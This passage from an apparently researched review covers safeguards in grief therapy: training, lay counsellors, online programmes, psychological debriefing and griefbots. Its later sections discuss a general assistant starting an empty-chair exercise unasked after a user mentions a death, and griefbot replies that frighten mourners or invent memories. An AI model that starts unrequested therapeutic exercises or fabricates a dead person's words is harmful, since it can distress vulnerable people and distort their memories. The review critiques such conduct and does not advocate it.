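The therapists in the CGT trials were already experienced clinicians, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and grief counsellors. They attended a workshop, then treated at least two training cases, and often needed a third to become competent. They recorded every session, and therapist and supervisor listened to the recording separately before discussing it. A supervision group met weekly throughout the studies.

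Some of the training concerns the therapist's own feelings. Shear warns that people learning CGT may have intrusive thoughts or dreams about death, and that imaginal revisiting, in which the patient retells the death, is usually the hardest procedure for therapists as well as patients. A therapist's hesitation may also be a problem for the patient. Of the three early CGT patients who left because of the retelling, two had a new therapist with mixed feelings about the treatment. This is very little evidence, but it fits Shear's advice that therapists should be clear about why they are doing the exercise before asking a patient to do it.

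Gamoneda and colleagues set a more formal standard. Their trial will have at least six therapists, each with a psychology degree, a further clinical qualification and at least level B accreditation from the International Society for Emotion-Focused Therapy. The society's *Minimum Training Standards for Couples Therapy Training Programs* (2025) lists five levels: basic training, supervised practice, certified therapist, supervisor and trainer. Level B is therefore one step below certified therapist.

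These therapists then take a two-day, 16-hour course on adapting the method to grief. For the next three to twelve months, they bring recordings of their sessions to a two-hour supervision group each week, which adds roughly 26 to 104 hours. They may treat trial participants only once they average at least four on a nine-part scale of how well they follow the method. Raters score two ten-minute segments from consecutive sessions on qualities including empathy, whether the therapist notices signs that a particular exercise might be suitable, and whether the therapist overpowers the client. Supervision continues every two weeks until the treatment ends.

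The score measures whether a therapist can do emotion-focused therapy as its developers intend, not whether the therapist's clients recover. A twenty-minute recording may also contain no moment when a client becomes overwhelmed.

Psychodrama directors train for longer. The Psychodrama Association for Europe's *Training Curriculum Standards and Hours* (2022) divides training into two levels, and only the second qualifies someone as a director or therapist. The listed parts of the first level total about 350 hours, including 180 in a regular training group and 75 of study with peers. In the United States, people seeking certification as a practitioner have had to complete 780 hours. *It's A Long Way to TEP-perary* describes how two trainees from Kentucky, who wrote it, did so over 24 years, mostly in blocks of no more than 35 hours in Colorado, a 21-hour drive away.

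No trial seems to have compared therapists with more and fewer hours of training in any of these methods. The hours required are also unrelated to the strength of the evidence. CGT has the best trials, and experienced clinicians need only a workshop and a few supervised cases to train in it. Psychodrama requires hundreds of hours and has no controlled trial for prolonged grief disorder (PGD). It may well need more training, since the director has to look after a whole group, but the profession set the figure of 780 hours by judgement, not by measuring how much training is enough.

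### Lay counsellors in a refugee settlement

*Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder by Trained Lay Counselors*, by Neuner, Onyut and colleagues, reports on a trial in Uganda that tested whether people without a professional background can guide others through painful memories. The participants were 277 Rwandan and Somali refugees with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in the Nakivale settlement. The trial did not study grief as such, but the exercise was close to imaginal revisiting because participants relived the worst events of their lives as they described them.

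The nine counsellors were refugees from the same communities, with an average age of 27. One had only primary schooling, seven had been to secondary school and one to university. Five had PTSD themselves, at the time or earlier in life, and the trainers gave them treatment as part of the course. The training lasted six weeks and covered listening and empathy as well as the specific methods. The counsellors then worked under close supervision before seeing clients on their own. Supervision continued every week, and supervisors sat in on some sessions.

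The researchers compared two treatments with no treatment. In narrative exposure therapy, the participant told the story of their life from birth, and the counsellor wrote it down. When the story reached a traumatic event, the counsellor asked what the person was feeling, thinking and noticing in their body, and did not move on until the reaction had eased. At the end, participants received their written biography. The other treatment was flexible counselling, in which counsellors could use problem solving, grief work, this kind of retelling or whatever else seemed to suit the client. Both treatments took six sessions of one to two hours.

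| Group | Assigned | Refused or left treatment | No longer had PTSD nine months after the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative exposure therapy | 111 | 4 (4%) | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Flexible counselling | 111 | 22 (20%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| No treatment | 55 | – | 7 of 19 (37%) |

People in both treatments did much better than those who had none, and very few dropped out of the therapy that required them to relive the trauma. Neuner and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed because they wanted the written biography. The low dropout rate is still evidence that most people can tolerate reliving a trauma with a lay counsellor.

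The follow-up was weak because the experts who made the final diagnoses could find only 108 of the 277 participants. Rumours of forced repatriation may have sent some Rwandans into hiding, and many Somalis had moved abroad through a resettlement programme, mainly to the United States. The missing participants had been similar to the others at the start, but nobody knows how they fared afterwards. The advantage over no treatment was also smaller than in an earlier trial of narrative exposure by professional therapists. That might be due to the counsellors' skill, or to the better living conditions in Nakivale, where untreated people also improved.

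The trial used counsellors without a professional qualification but kept most of the other safeguards. The counsellors explained the treatment in the first session, knew how to continue until distress subsided, and had someone to consult every week. The trial is good evidence that a degree isn't essential for this work, but it didn't test counsellors who have neither training nor supervision.

The evidence on who can deliver treatment is thinner for grief itself. In *Nursing Interventions in Primary Care for the Management of Maladaptive Grief*, Rodríguez-Álvaro, Brito-Brito and colleagues (2024) looked for studies of community nurses, who often know a family before the death and may visit afterwards. They found no experiment in which nurses gave the treatment, and psychology specialists provided or oversaw it in all the experimental studies they included.

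### Grief therapy in writing

Internet programmes treat grief without a therapist in the room. The best results come from a German programme, which Kaiser, Nagl and colleagues tested with 87 adults in *Therapist-Assisted Web-Based Intervention for Prolonged Grief Disorder After Cancer Bereavement* (2022). Participants completed ten 45-minute writing tasks in five weeks. In the first four, they described the loss repeatedly and in detail, including what they had felt in their bodies. In the next four, they wrote to an imaginary friend with the same loss, which encouraged them to offer the friend an understanding they might not have given themselves. They ended with a letter to someone involved in the loss, who could be the dead person.

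Average scores on the Inventory of Complicated Grief fell from 39.0 to 27.5 among people who did the writing and from 36.9 to 36.0 among those on the waiting list. The difference between the groups at the end was large (d = 0.80). A third of those who completed the treatment made a clinically significant improvement by a strict definition, compared with 2% of those on the waiting list. Grief was lower still a year later, but there was no comparison group by then because the people on the waiting list had also had the treatment.

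Participants never met their therapists in person, but each participant's therapist phoned before treatment to check for suicidal thoughts, psychosis and dissociation. Psychologists replied to every piece of writing within 24 hours. Participants rated their mood before and after each task and filled in a weekly depression questionnaire, which was used to monitor suicidal thoughts. Anyone who missed a session received up to two reminders and then a phone call. Only 89 of the 222 people who filled in the screening questionnaire met the criteria and gave consent, so the result applies to a carefully selected group.

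Treml and colleagues used a version of the same programme in 2021 with 58 people bereaved by suicide. *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* (Finucane, Canny and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gains lasted twelve months. *Grief Intervention in Suicide Loss Survivors through Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* reports that guilt and shame decreased further after treatment ended, but depression did not. These results are encouraging because therapists are most cautious about revisiting the death after losses such as suicide, but participants again received feedback on their writing.

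Monitoring doesn't prevent all unwanted effects. Kaiser and colleagues observed none, but when Berglund and colleagues asked their ten remaining Swedish participants directly, five reported some. One had cried for hours. Another had stayed at home for several weeks and could not eat or sleep well. A third had more flashbacks, which still affected her when treatment ended. Three of the five said they no longer felt any effects by then. In this programme, a psychologist had assessed everyone, read their exercises and phoned people who showed signs of deterioration. Without that contact, it would presumably have been easier for someone to spend weeks at home unnoticed.

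### What happens with less contact

*Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults* reports the most direct comparison, a trial that randomly assigned 31 adults to work through a website called GROw or to have the same treatment by video with a therapist. The website group had a weekly support call of 10 to 15 minutes, and the video group had sessions of about an hour. Half of the website group dropped out (8 of 16), compared with a third of the video group (5 of 15). With such small groups, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly half the time.

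In the video group, five people left before their first session and everyone else finished treatment. In the website group, three people left before completing the first module and five left during modules 4 to 6, which were devoted to writing about the meaning of the loss. Those five may have found the writing too painful to do alone, or too long. The researchers had planned about an hour per module, but people needed between five and nine and a half hours on average.

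Participants who finished the website programme valued the short calls. One said the calls meant "Not feeling detached and alone with the computer screen". Others said the calls made them feel obliged to keep going, or helped them understand why they had got stuck on an exercise.

With no contact at all, most people may drop out. In *The Efficacy and Usability of an Unguided Web-Based Grief Intervention*, only 45 of 882 people assigned to a twelve-module programme during the COVID-19 pandemic completed it. The Spanish researchers cite a trial of 114 Mexican adults as evidence that a self-applied programme can reduce grief. This is probably the same trial, since the 45 people who finished and the 69 on its waiting list add up to 114. If so, the reported benefit applies to the one in twenty people who finished the programme.

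| Programme | Contact during treatment | Dropped out or did not finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German writing programme | Written feedback within 24 hours | 11% |
| Swedish programme | Weekly written feedback | 29% |
| Earlier guided trial of the Swedish programme | Guidance from a therapist | 42% |
| Earlier unguided trial of the Swedish programme | None | 41% |
| Spanish treatment by video | Weekly hour with a therapist | 33% |
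| Spanish website | Weekly call of 10 to 15 minutes | 50% |
| Twelve-module pandemic programme | None | 95% |

The difference in dropout between guided and unguided treatment is less consistent than the most extreme results suggest. Berglund and colleagues report almost the same dropout for the guided and unguided trials of their programme, although the guided trial treated people bereaved by traffic accidents and the unguided one treated people bereaved during the pandemic. The studies also define dropout differently. The length of the programme, the effort needed to join and the kind of death could all affect dropout as much as the therapist does.

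Treatment without a therapist can also help. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for Family Bereavement Care* describes a Dutch trial of an eight-week unguided programme that included exposure to memories and reminders of the loss. The 21 people who used it had less severe grief and post-traumatic stress than the 32 on a waiting list. They spoke to an interviewer by telephone before and after the programme, so they did have some human contact. Other web programmes have been less effective. *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* reports no significant benefit from a programme for older adults, a result the researchers partly attribute to the pandemic.

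*Web-Based Bereavement Care*, a meta-analysis, lists the amount of therapist support among the factors that still need study, and Kaiser and colleagues also leave the role of that support to future research. In the trial *A French-Language Web-Based Intervention Targeting Prolonged Grief Symptoms* (Debrot, Efinger and colleagues, 2024), people could ask for guidance when they wanted it. This might suit those who find weekly contact a burden, but someone who is ashamed, numb or very depressed may be the least likely to ask.

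Contact with other mourners is a different kind of support. Finucane and colleagues found that people valued online communities for company at any hour, but that insensitive comments in unmoderated forums upset some of them. *A protocol for a pilot randomised controlled trial* cites research suggesting that peer-led online groups are not enough to improve grief symptoms.

### The empty chair as self-help

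OpenUp's *Coping with Grief*, a one-page handout, contains a complete empty-chair dialogue for the reader to do alone. They speak from one chair and answer from the other, then return to the first to reflect and consider practical steps. The last line suggests talking to a psychologist if the emotions feel overwhelming.

The handout has a few of the usual safeguards. Readers can look through the whole exercise before they start, so nothing need surprise them, and they can stop whenever they like. The return to the original chair is a sort of planned close. But the handout has no questions about suicide, trauma or how recently the person died, and the advice about a psychologist comes after the exercise. OpenUp also says that switching chairs can give insight into the other person's feelings. When that person is dead, this overstates what the exercise can do, because the reader makes up the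 reply.

No trial of such a handout appears to exist, but Gamoneda and colleagues' planned trial should show more clearly what a therapist adds. It will randomly assign people to eight to ten weekly one-hour therapy sessions or to ten weekly self-help exercises. The researchers plan to recruit 144 people, to have 128 left after dropout, and to follow them for twelve months from the start. The trial has no results yet, and the researchers expect recruitment alone to take two years.

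Both groups will have the same preliminary interviews, exclusion criteria and weekly questionnaires, with referral for anyone in intense distress. The trial will therefore compare therapy with self-help that includes quite a lot of supervision. Good results in the self-help group would be little evidence that a handout found online helps people who use it without that supervision.

A result of "no significant difference" would also be hard to interpret. The researchers chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5). If the therapist's real contribution were only as large as the advantage of grief-specific over present-centred therapy in the German trial (d = 0.28), the chance of detecting it would be about one in three.

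### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Of these studies, only the small Spanish trial randomly assigned some people to have a safeguard and others to go without it. The evidence is strongest for training combined with supervision, because the Ugandan counsellors, who had both but no professional degree, achieved good results. The minimum amount of training needed is unknown. Regular contact with a person probably helps people finish a programme, judging by the Spanish video group and the 5% completion rate in the pandemic programme. But even this is uncertain, because dropout was similar in the guided and unguided versions of the Swedish programme. It is also unknown whether contact makes the exercises safer.

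The case for assessment, distress ratings, a planned close and calls between sessions rests mainly on professional judgement. The successful treatments used most of these safeguards, so their results can't show what would happen without them. That is a reason to be cautious about removing them. Trials are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because few ethics committees would allow one and it would need to be very large. If skipping the assessment doubled the rate of serious harm from 1 in 200 people to 1 in 100, researchers would need more than 9,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three CGT trials together had 641.

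Asking about suicidal thoughts takes a few minutes, and little is lost if the answer is no. 780 hours of training is harder to justify this way, because long training is expensive and limits how many people can get help.

The need for consent doesn't depend on trial results in the same way. Even if an exercise worked equally well on people who hadn't agreed to it, a therapist would still owe them the chance to refuse.

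## Offering grief help to people who have not asked for it

People in the main trials of grief treatment had sought help, and an assessor had confirmed that their grief was severe enough to treat. A general assistant that starts an empty-chair dialogue because a user mentions a death skips both steps. Researchers have tested offering help without these steps after bereavement and other kinds of trauma, and the results are much less encouraging.

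### All bereaved people, people at risk and people already struggling

*The Effectiveness of Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Bereaved Persons* (Currier, Neimeyer and Berman, 2008) pooled 61 controlled studies comparing people who received help with people who received none. The help ranged from psychotherapy and support groups to writing and social activities. It averaged eight sessions and came about 14 months after the death. Overall, it had a small effect when it ended and no statistically significant effect at follow-up, on average eight months later.

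The results depended heavily on who received the help. Some programmes accepted anyone who was bereaved. Others took people at higher risk, such as parents whose children had died violently, or only people assessed as struggling. *The Efficacy of Bereavement Interventions* (Avis, Missler and colleagues, 2025) gives the effect sizes.

| Who received help | Effect after treatment (d) | Effect at follow-up (d) |
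| --- | --- | --- |
| Any bereaved person | Not significant | Not significant |
| People at higher risk | 0.14 | Not significant |
| People already struggling | 0.53 | 0.58 |

If scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of treated people who were already struggling ended treatment better off than the average untreated person. For people at higher risk, the figure was 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected if treatment had no effect.

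Help for all bereaved people failed because untreated people in these studies also improved with time, which left the treated groups little room to do better. The help did not make the average person worse. The questionnaires may be another reason. Avis and colleagues point out that many bereaved people score low on questionnaires about severe grief to begin with, so their scores can't improve much. They suggest measuring general distress instead.

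A 2011 meta-analysis of randomised trials by Wittouck and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, nine of the 14 trials tested programmes of one to twelve sessions meant to prevent complicated grief, mostly among high-risk groups such as widowed people and those bereaved by suicide. After treatment, grief scores were almost the same as in the control groups. The difference was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.11), where a negative number favours treatment, so even a small benefit of 0.2 was unlikely. At follow-up, the difference was 0.13 in favour of the control groups, but this was not significant.

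In the other five trials, which treated people who already had complicated grief, the difference was −0.53 after treatment. It was −1.38 at follow-up, but that figure comes from a single study of 23 patients.

Newer reviews include many more trials but provide less information about who benefits. Johannsen and colleagues (2019) pooled 31 randomised trials with 4,760 adults and found effect sizes of 0.41 after treatment and 0.45 at follow-up. Effects were larger when more time had passed since the death, perhaps because people who still want help after a year or two need it more. *Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026) reviewed 169 randomised trials and found moderately strong evidence for individual psychotherapy. The evidence for self-help, peer support and writing was conflicting or insufficient, or showed no benefit. A psychiatrist who rated the review for other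 clinicians objected that it had combined normal and pathological grief.

If an assistant offers grief help to a user only because they mentioned a death, that user resembles the people in the programmes open to anyone. The results of those programmes give no reason to expect a benefit, even though most offered far more than one exercise. As in the dispute over the 38% deterioration figure, average effects can't show whether a few people would be harmed.

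### Whether asking for help makes a difference

The user in the opening case did bring up their father, so studies of people who seek help themselves may be more relevant. In their 1999 meta-analysis, Allumbaugh and Hoyt found an average effect of 0.43 for grief counselling, which they noted was small beside the 0.80 typical of psychotherapy for other problems. Among people who had sought treatment, the effects were about as large as those of other psychotherapy, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison news release and Bonanno and Lilienfeld both report.

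This comparison is between studies, and the people who sought help probably differed in other ways. Allumbaugh and Hoyt suggested that help-seekers were more distressed. If so, they may have benefited because they had more grief to relieve, and a very distressed person who never asked for help might benefit just as much. People who ask may also be more willing to do the exercises.

The 2008 review gives less support to the idea that asking for help matters in itself. Studies of people referred for help had better results at the end of treatment than studies that relied on vigorous outreach, but the advantage had faded by follow-up. Distress at the start predicted much better who would benefit. Larson and Hoyt object to drawing broad conclusions from such reviews because the reviews combine people recruited in different ways, at different times after a death and for different treatments. Their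 objection to the overall averages is fair, and it also makes the comparison between referral and outreach less certain.

The opening case falls between the two groups. The user chose to write about the father at one in the morning, which suggests at least some distress, but did not ask for treatment. Someone who wants help with the wording of a eulogy shows even less sign of needing treatment. The results for people who seek treatment therefore support asking either user what they want, but are weak evidence for starting an exercise.

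### Debriefing after a traumatic event

Psychological debriefing, a session in which people go over a traumatic event soon after it happens, is the clearest warning about well-meant early help. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the best-known version in the 1980s for groups of emergency workers. Its seven stages are an introduction, the facts of the event, people's thoughts, their emotional reactions, reassurance that such reactions are normal, planning for the future and a close. Employers and hospitals later used debriefing with people including bank staff, burns patients and women who had miscarried. Some UK police forces made it compulsory.

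*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) is a systematic review of 15 trials, published by Cochrane. Each trial tested a single debriefing session within a month of a traumatic event. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce depression or anxiety. More people dropped out of the debriefing groups than the control groups.

Two trials with long follow-ups found that debriefed people did worse.

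- Jonathan Bisson and colleagues randomly assigned people in hospital with burns to an individual debriefing within two weeks or to no debriefing. Thirteen months after the injury, the odds of PTSD were 2.51 times as high in the debriefed group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.24 to 5.09. If 10% of people without debriefing had PTSD, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 22% with it.
- Michael Hobbs and colleagues debriefed road accident victims within 48 hours. Among those with severe symptoms at the start, the debriefed group was already doing worse at four months and still was at three years. People with mild symptoms at the start did about equally well with or without debriefing.

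The three-year result in the Hobbs trial is based on only 61 participants, and the statistical test for those with severe early symptoms implies a comparison of just 16. The review prints that test's P value as .23, but the reported test result corresponds to about .023. The burns trial also lost more people from one group than the other, so its odds ratio could be wrong if those who recovered were more likely to stop answering.

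Other trials found neither benefit nor harm. One assigned 236 people to emotional debriefing, educational debriefing or no debriefing, and symptoms fell in all three groups with no significant difference between them. Another compared group debriefing, stress education and no help among 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission and also found no difference. Taken together, the trials suggest that one early session does little for most people and may harm some of those who are most distressed.

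Rose and colleagues excluded grief counselling, so none of these results concerns it. They mention a study of crisis intervention, a forerunner of debriefing that encouraged people to release their emotions. The intervention had no effect in the short term but an adverse effect on bereavement after 18 months. This study is closer to grief than the burns trial, but it is a single study from the 1970s that did not meet the review's criteria.

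### Why debriefing might harm people

Rose and colleagues suggest several explanations. The first is that debriefing brings back the event vividly and ends before the distress has time to fade. Treatments for established PTSD also stir up distress, but they repeat the exercise until it becomes easier to bear. Ms. A, the widow who had complicated grief treatment (CGT), improved only after several retellings, and a debriefing would have ended after the first.

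Shame could make this worse. Someone who lost control of their bladder in a crash, or who believes they caused the crash, may relive the shame throughout the session without mentioning it, so nobody can respond to it. The reviewers doubt that anyone but a skilled and sensitive therapist would discover it. The user who never apologised to their father may also be hiding something about the quarrel that they are ashamed of.

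Debriefing may also lead people to see ordinary distress as the start of an illness, and so to expect symptoms they would not otherwise have had. And it may disrupt a useful defence, because some people recover by avoiding the memory for a while. No trial in the review tested these explanations against one another.

Some chat exercises resemble debriefing more than others. Asking a user to relive the phone call from the hospital three days after a death would be very close to it. Asking them to apologize to a father who died nine years ago would come long after the death and would not require them to recount a traumatic event. But either exercise could end while the user is still very upset, with no plan to repeat it.

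### Objections to the debriefing trials

Defenders of debriefing argue that the two trials that found harm were unfair tests. In both, the debriefed people had worse injuries than the control group. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) reports that adjusting for this removed the harmful effect in the burns trial and left only a marginal one in the road accident trial. Rose and colleagues report that adjusting the burns trial for initial distress made no difference. Both can be true because injury and distress are different things. Still, the imbalance in injuries makes the evidence of harm weaker than the odds ratio suggests.

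The trials also departed from Mitchell's method. Some sessions lasted less than an hour, facilitators often lacked adequate training, and they went through the event in detail, although the method called for a brief overview. The participants were individual patients rather than teams of colleagues. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) accepted that no trial of the method as originally designed had met its standards.

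But later studies of workers have not shown that debriefing works. Stileman and Jones looked at trauma at work and found no consistent evidence that debriefing reduced PTSD symptoms, even when they included weaker study designs. A randomised trial by Tuckey and Scott compared Mitchell's group method with stress education and with screening alone. According to *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries*, stress symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups. People in the active groups drank less a month later, but the reduction did not last.

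The objections may mean that the two trials don't count against Mitchell's method, but they also make the trials more relevant to an AI assistant. Some researchers have concluded from the trials that debriefing shouldn't happen too soon, last less than an hour, be led by untrained facilitators or probe too hard for details. An unprompted chat exercise would probably be short, and the assistant would have no clinical training. If the assistant hadn't asked when the death happened, it couldn't know whether the exercise came too soon.

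### What guidelines recommend now

NICE, as quoted by Stileman and Jones, tells clinicians to "not offer psychologically-focused debriefing for the prevention or treatment of PTSD". The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* rates debriefing as having no research support and being potentially harmful. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits from multi-session programmes, but does not recommend them for everyone exposed to trauma because the evidence is too uncertain.

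Rose and colleagues prefer to identify people with symptoms and treat them. They cite four trials in which several sessions of therapy helped such people. They also think it may be safer to let someone tell the story in their own way than to have a clinician insist on going back over it. Psychological first aid similarly offers comfort, information and practical help, usually without asking the person to recount the event. It seems a sensible alternative, although there is little evidence that it works.

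A single session can help. O'Neill, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, describe an earlier overview in which 20 of 24 reviews found some benefit from single-session programmes for problems such as anxiety, depression and substance use. A 2017 meta-analysis found that programmes people completed by themselves were no less effective than those with a therapist. These programmes mostly teach skills such as problem solving, and people choose to take part. O'Neill and colleagues say debriefing failed partly because it pushed people into their emotions before they were ready. If they are right, it would be safer for an assistant to begin by explaining how grief usually changes than by telling the user to picture their father.

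### Reaching people who avoid the subject

The best argument for approaching bereaved people is that some of those who most need help will never ask for it. Someone who cannot bear to hear their dead husband's name is unlikely to call a grief clinic. A service that waits for requests could therefore miss the people whose avoidance is prolonging their grief.

Experts quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) want dedicated staff to contact all bereaved people, with trained grief specialists in the community and "champions" in workplaces, schools and places of worship. *Prolonged grief disorder in end-of-life care* recommends supporting families before and after a patient's death and assessing them for prolonged grief at six months.

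Silence isn't a reliable sign of avoidance, though. Bonanno and Lilienfeld cite research in which about half of bereaved people had little or no grief or depression even in the early months. If one person in twenty has prolonged grief disorder (PGD) after an ordinary death, an exercise given to everyone would reach 19 people without it for each person with it. PGD is much more common after a suicide or disaster, so the case for contacting people is stronger then.

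The evidence on help for people bereaved by suicide is mixed. Avis and colleagues describe a review of eight studies that found some benefit but described it as unreliable, and another of eleven controlled studies that found benefits for ordinary grief but not for complicated grief. A third review included two studies that measured complicated grief. Only one found a preventive effect, and only in people with many suicidal thoughts. These findings concern the help people received, so they don't show how much it mattered who made the first contact.

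Studies of families support outreach somewhat more. One review of 17 studies concluded that fairly brief programmes can prevent more serious problems in children who have lost a parent. Another review, of three studies of bereaved parents, found no overall benefit, but very distressed mothers improved. Ahluwalia and colleagues found weak evidence that extra contact with health care staff may ease depression after a death.

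Contacting bereaved people and then treating only those who need it seems to combine the advantages of outreach and assessment, but it depends on screening. *Interventions to Improve Care of Bereaved Persons*, a report by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found too little evidence to judge how accurate screening is, how people experience it or whether it causes harm. The Inventory of Complicated Grief did well at identifying people with severe grief, but no study had compared it with a clinical diagnosis of the newly defined disorder.

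When someone avoids the subject, outreach workers can also help without starting an evocative exercise. They can ask how the person is managing, explain what help exists and ring again in a few months, since someone who refuses the first call may accept the next. The evidence for outreach does not suggest that the first contact should include an imagined conversation with the dead.

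## AI programs that speak as the dead person

Some bereaved people already talk to griefbots of people they have lost, on their own initiative. With a griefbot of their father, the user in the opening case could type the apology and read an answer a few seconds later. But Beauchemin (2026), in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*, reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to a griefbot after losing their partner.

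### How people make a griefbot

In the simplest kind of griefbot, the user describes the dead person's character, habits and favourite phrases to a general assistant and asks it to role-play as that person. This doesn't change the underlying model. It produces text that fits the description and fills the gaps with what such a person might say.

A more elaborate method is fine-tuning, which is further training a language model on the dead person's messages, emails and journals so that it writes more like them. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reports that some startups also use photos and voice recordings. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a man who built a "memorial companion" of his cousin but couldn't quite reproduce the cousin's twang. Almost two years after the death, he still chats with it about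 dating and his cousin's blues band. More data can improve the imitation, but even after training on ten years of messages, a model's answers about anything the person never wrote down are guesses.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish "explicit" services, which companies openly sell for talking to the dead, from "covert" ones, which people use this way although the companies don't advertise it. In an early interview study by Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023), people most often used Project December, which is explicit, and the companion app Replika, which is covert. People now use general assistants this way too. Of the 26 griefbot users in China whom Li and Lan (2026) interviewed for *Remember You*, 20 had used a general assistant, most often ByteDance's Doubao.

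### Replies the mourner did not write

A griefbot's reply usually reaches the mourner before anyone else has read it. In an empty-chair dialogue, by contrast, the mourner supplies the dead person's words, and in psychodrama a director can stop an actor who gets them wrong.

Christi Angel talked to a simulation of her dead partner, Cameroun, and later appeared in the 2024 documentary *Eternal You*. The griefbot told her that he was "in hell". Hatherley and colleagues report that Angel, a practising Christian, found this highly distressing. She said she had known all along that it was an AI system, but once she started chatting she felt she was talking to Cameroun.

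The program could have produced that line while working normally. A language model continues a conversation with plausible text, and many stories about contacting the dead contain something similar. A client in an empty-chair dialogue might also imagine her partner in hell, but her therapist would then learn what she was afraid of. The griefbot's answer wasn't evidence of what Angel feared, and it could have given her a new fear.

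An unexpected reply can also be welcome. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for having thought that death might be better for her suffering grandmother. She talked about it with a simulation of her grandmother and felt forgiven. She knew the forgiveness wasn't real, but it made her feel much better. The user who never apologised might well get the same relief. But a program told to play a loving grandmother will probably forgive almost anything, so its forgiveness is weak evidence of what the real grandmother would have said.

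### Twenty minutes with each version

In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Morris and Brubaker describe the choices in designing such programs. One is whether the program speaks as the dead person, which they call reincarnation, or about them in the third person, which they call representation. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues tested both with 16 adults aged 22 to 50 in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026). Ten had chosen a grandparent for the program to portray, and only two had lost the person within the past year.

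Each participant chatted with both versions over Zoom, in random order, for about 20 minutes per version. A researcher put every message into ChatGPT by hand, checked the reply and copied it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message.

Participants generally found the first-person version closer and more convincing. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". The paper variously describes the person she had lost as her grandmother, mother and sister, so some of its details are unreliable. Another woman preferred the third-person version because it felt less like impersonation, and called the first-person one "almost too real".

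Tone mattered more to participants than factual accuracy. One man's griefbot described his stepfather's background correctly, but he lost interest when it greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. A woman found the third-person version more lifelike because her grandmother had always talked at her rather than with her.

Participants often ignored the third-person framing. Several called the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as speaking about their grandparent. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. This suggests that a disclaimer or a change of pronoun won't stop mourners from treating the program as the dead person if that is who they came to talk to.

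Most participants liked the experience but worried about repeated use, more often for other people than for themselves. One woman thought that her brother could become addicted to asking for an explanation of the death and that no answer would ever be enough for him.

The headline of Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026) says the research suggests that the technology can provide comfort and closure. Some participants reported both straight after a single session, but the researchers did not measure their grief. The study is also a poor guide to how often griefbots hurt people, because a researcher checked every reply before participants saw it. The researcher rarely needed to change much, which is mildly reassuring, but 16 people is far too few to rule out an occasional reply like the one Angel received.

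### Months of use

All 26 of Li and Lan's interviewees had used a griefbot for at least a month, and two had used one for two years. Most were in their twenties, and 20 were women. The interviews were audio calls that lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

These users put a lot of work into the simulation. They chose what to tell it, and one woman left out anything that might shame the family. When a griefbot sounded wrong, some users corrected it. One wrote, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others excused the mistakes. A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things reasoned that this was normal at his uncle's age.

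Many users valued having somewhere private to grieve at any hour. One woman had told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend answered that what was done was done. Another called her griefbot a crutch that could support her for a moment. Many were also wary of becoming dependent, and mistakes often reminded them that they were talking to a program.

Most participants said the conversations brought relief, but the sample is skewed towards satisfied users. Li and Lan recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and they required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who quit early after a terrible reply.

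### Changed memories of the dead

People interviewed also described changes in how they remembered the dead. At first, talking to the griefbot strengthened old memories. One woman had only vague memories of her grandmother and felt that the conversations deepened them. But the program could only return what she had put in, so the stories she told it became more prominent than the ones she left out.

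Users also began to idealise the dead person. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side "because I don't want my father to become like that." In complicated grief treatment (CGT), therapists discourage idealisation by asking clients about the dead person's annoying habits and what they don't miss.

Later, some users could no longer tell which memories were their own. A 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to the simulation of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up.

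She had built the simulation from her own recollections, so she could tell that a scarf she had never mentioned was almost certainly an invention. With a griefbot fine-tuned on thousands of her grandmother's messages, the scarf might have been real, and she would have had to search the messages to find out. Using more of the dead person's own words could therefore make an invented memory harder to detect.

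Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published in November 2026. *The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that Ward means false material from the program becomes part of the mourner's memory, where it may reshape or even replace existing memories. Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable. People change their picture of a dead parent when they imagine the parent's reactions or hear a sister's version of a family row. With a griefbot, though, the user didn't write the new material and can't easily check it.

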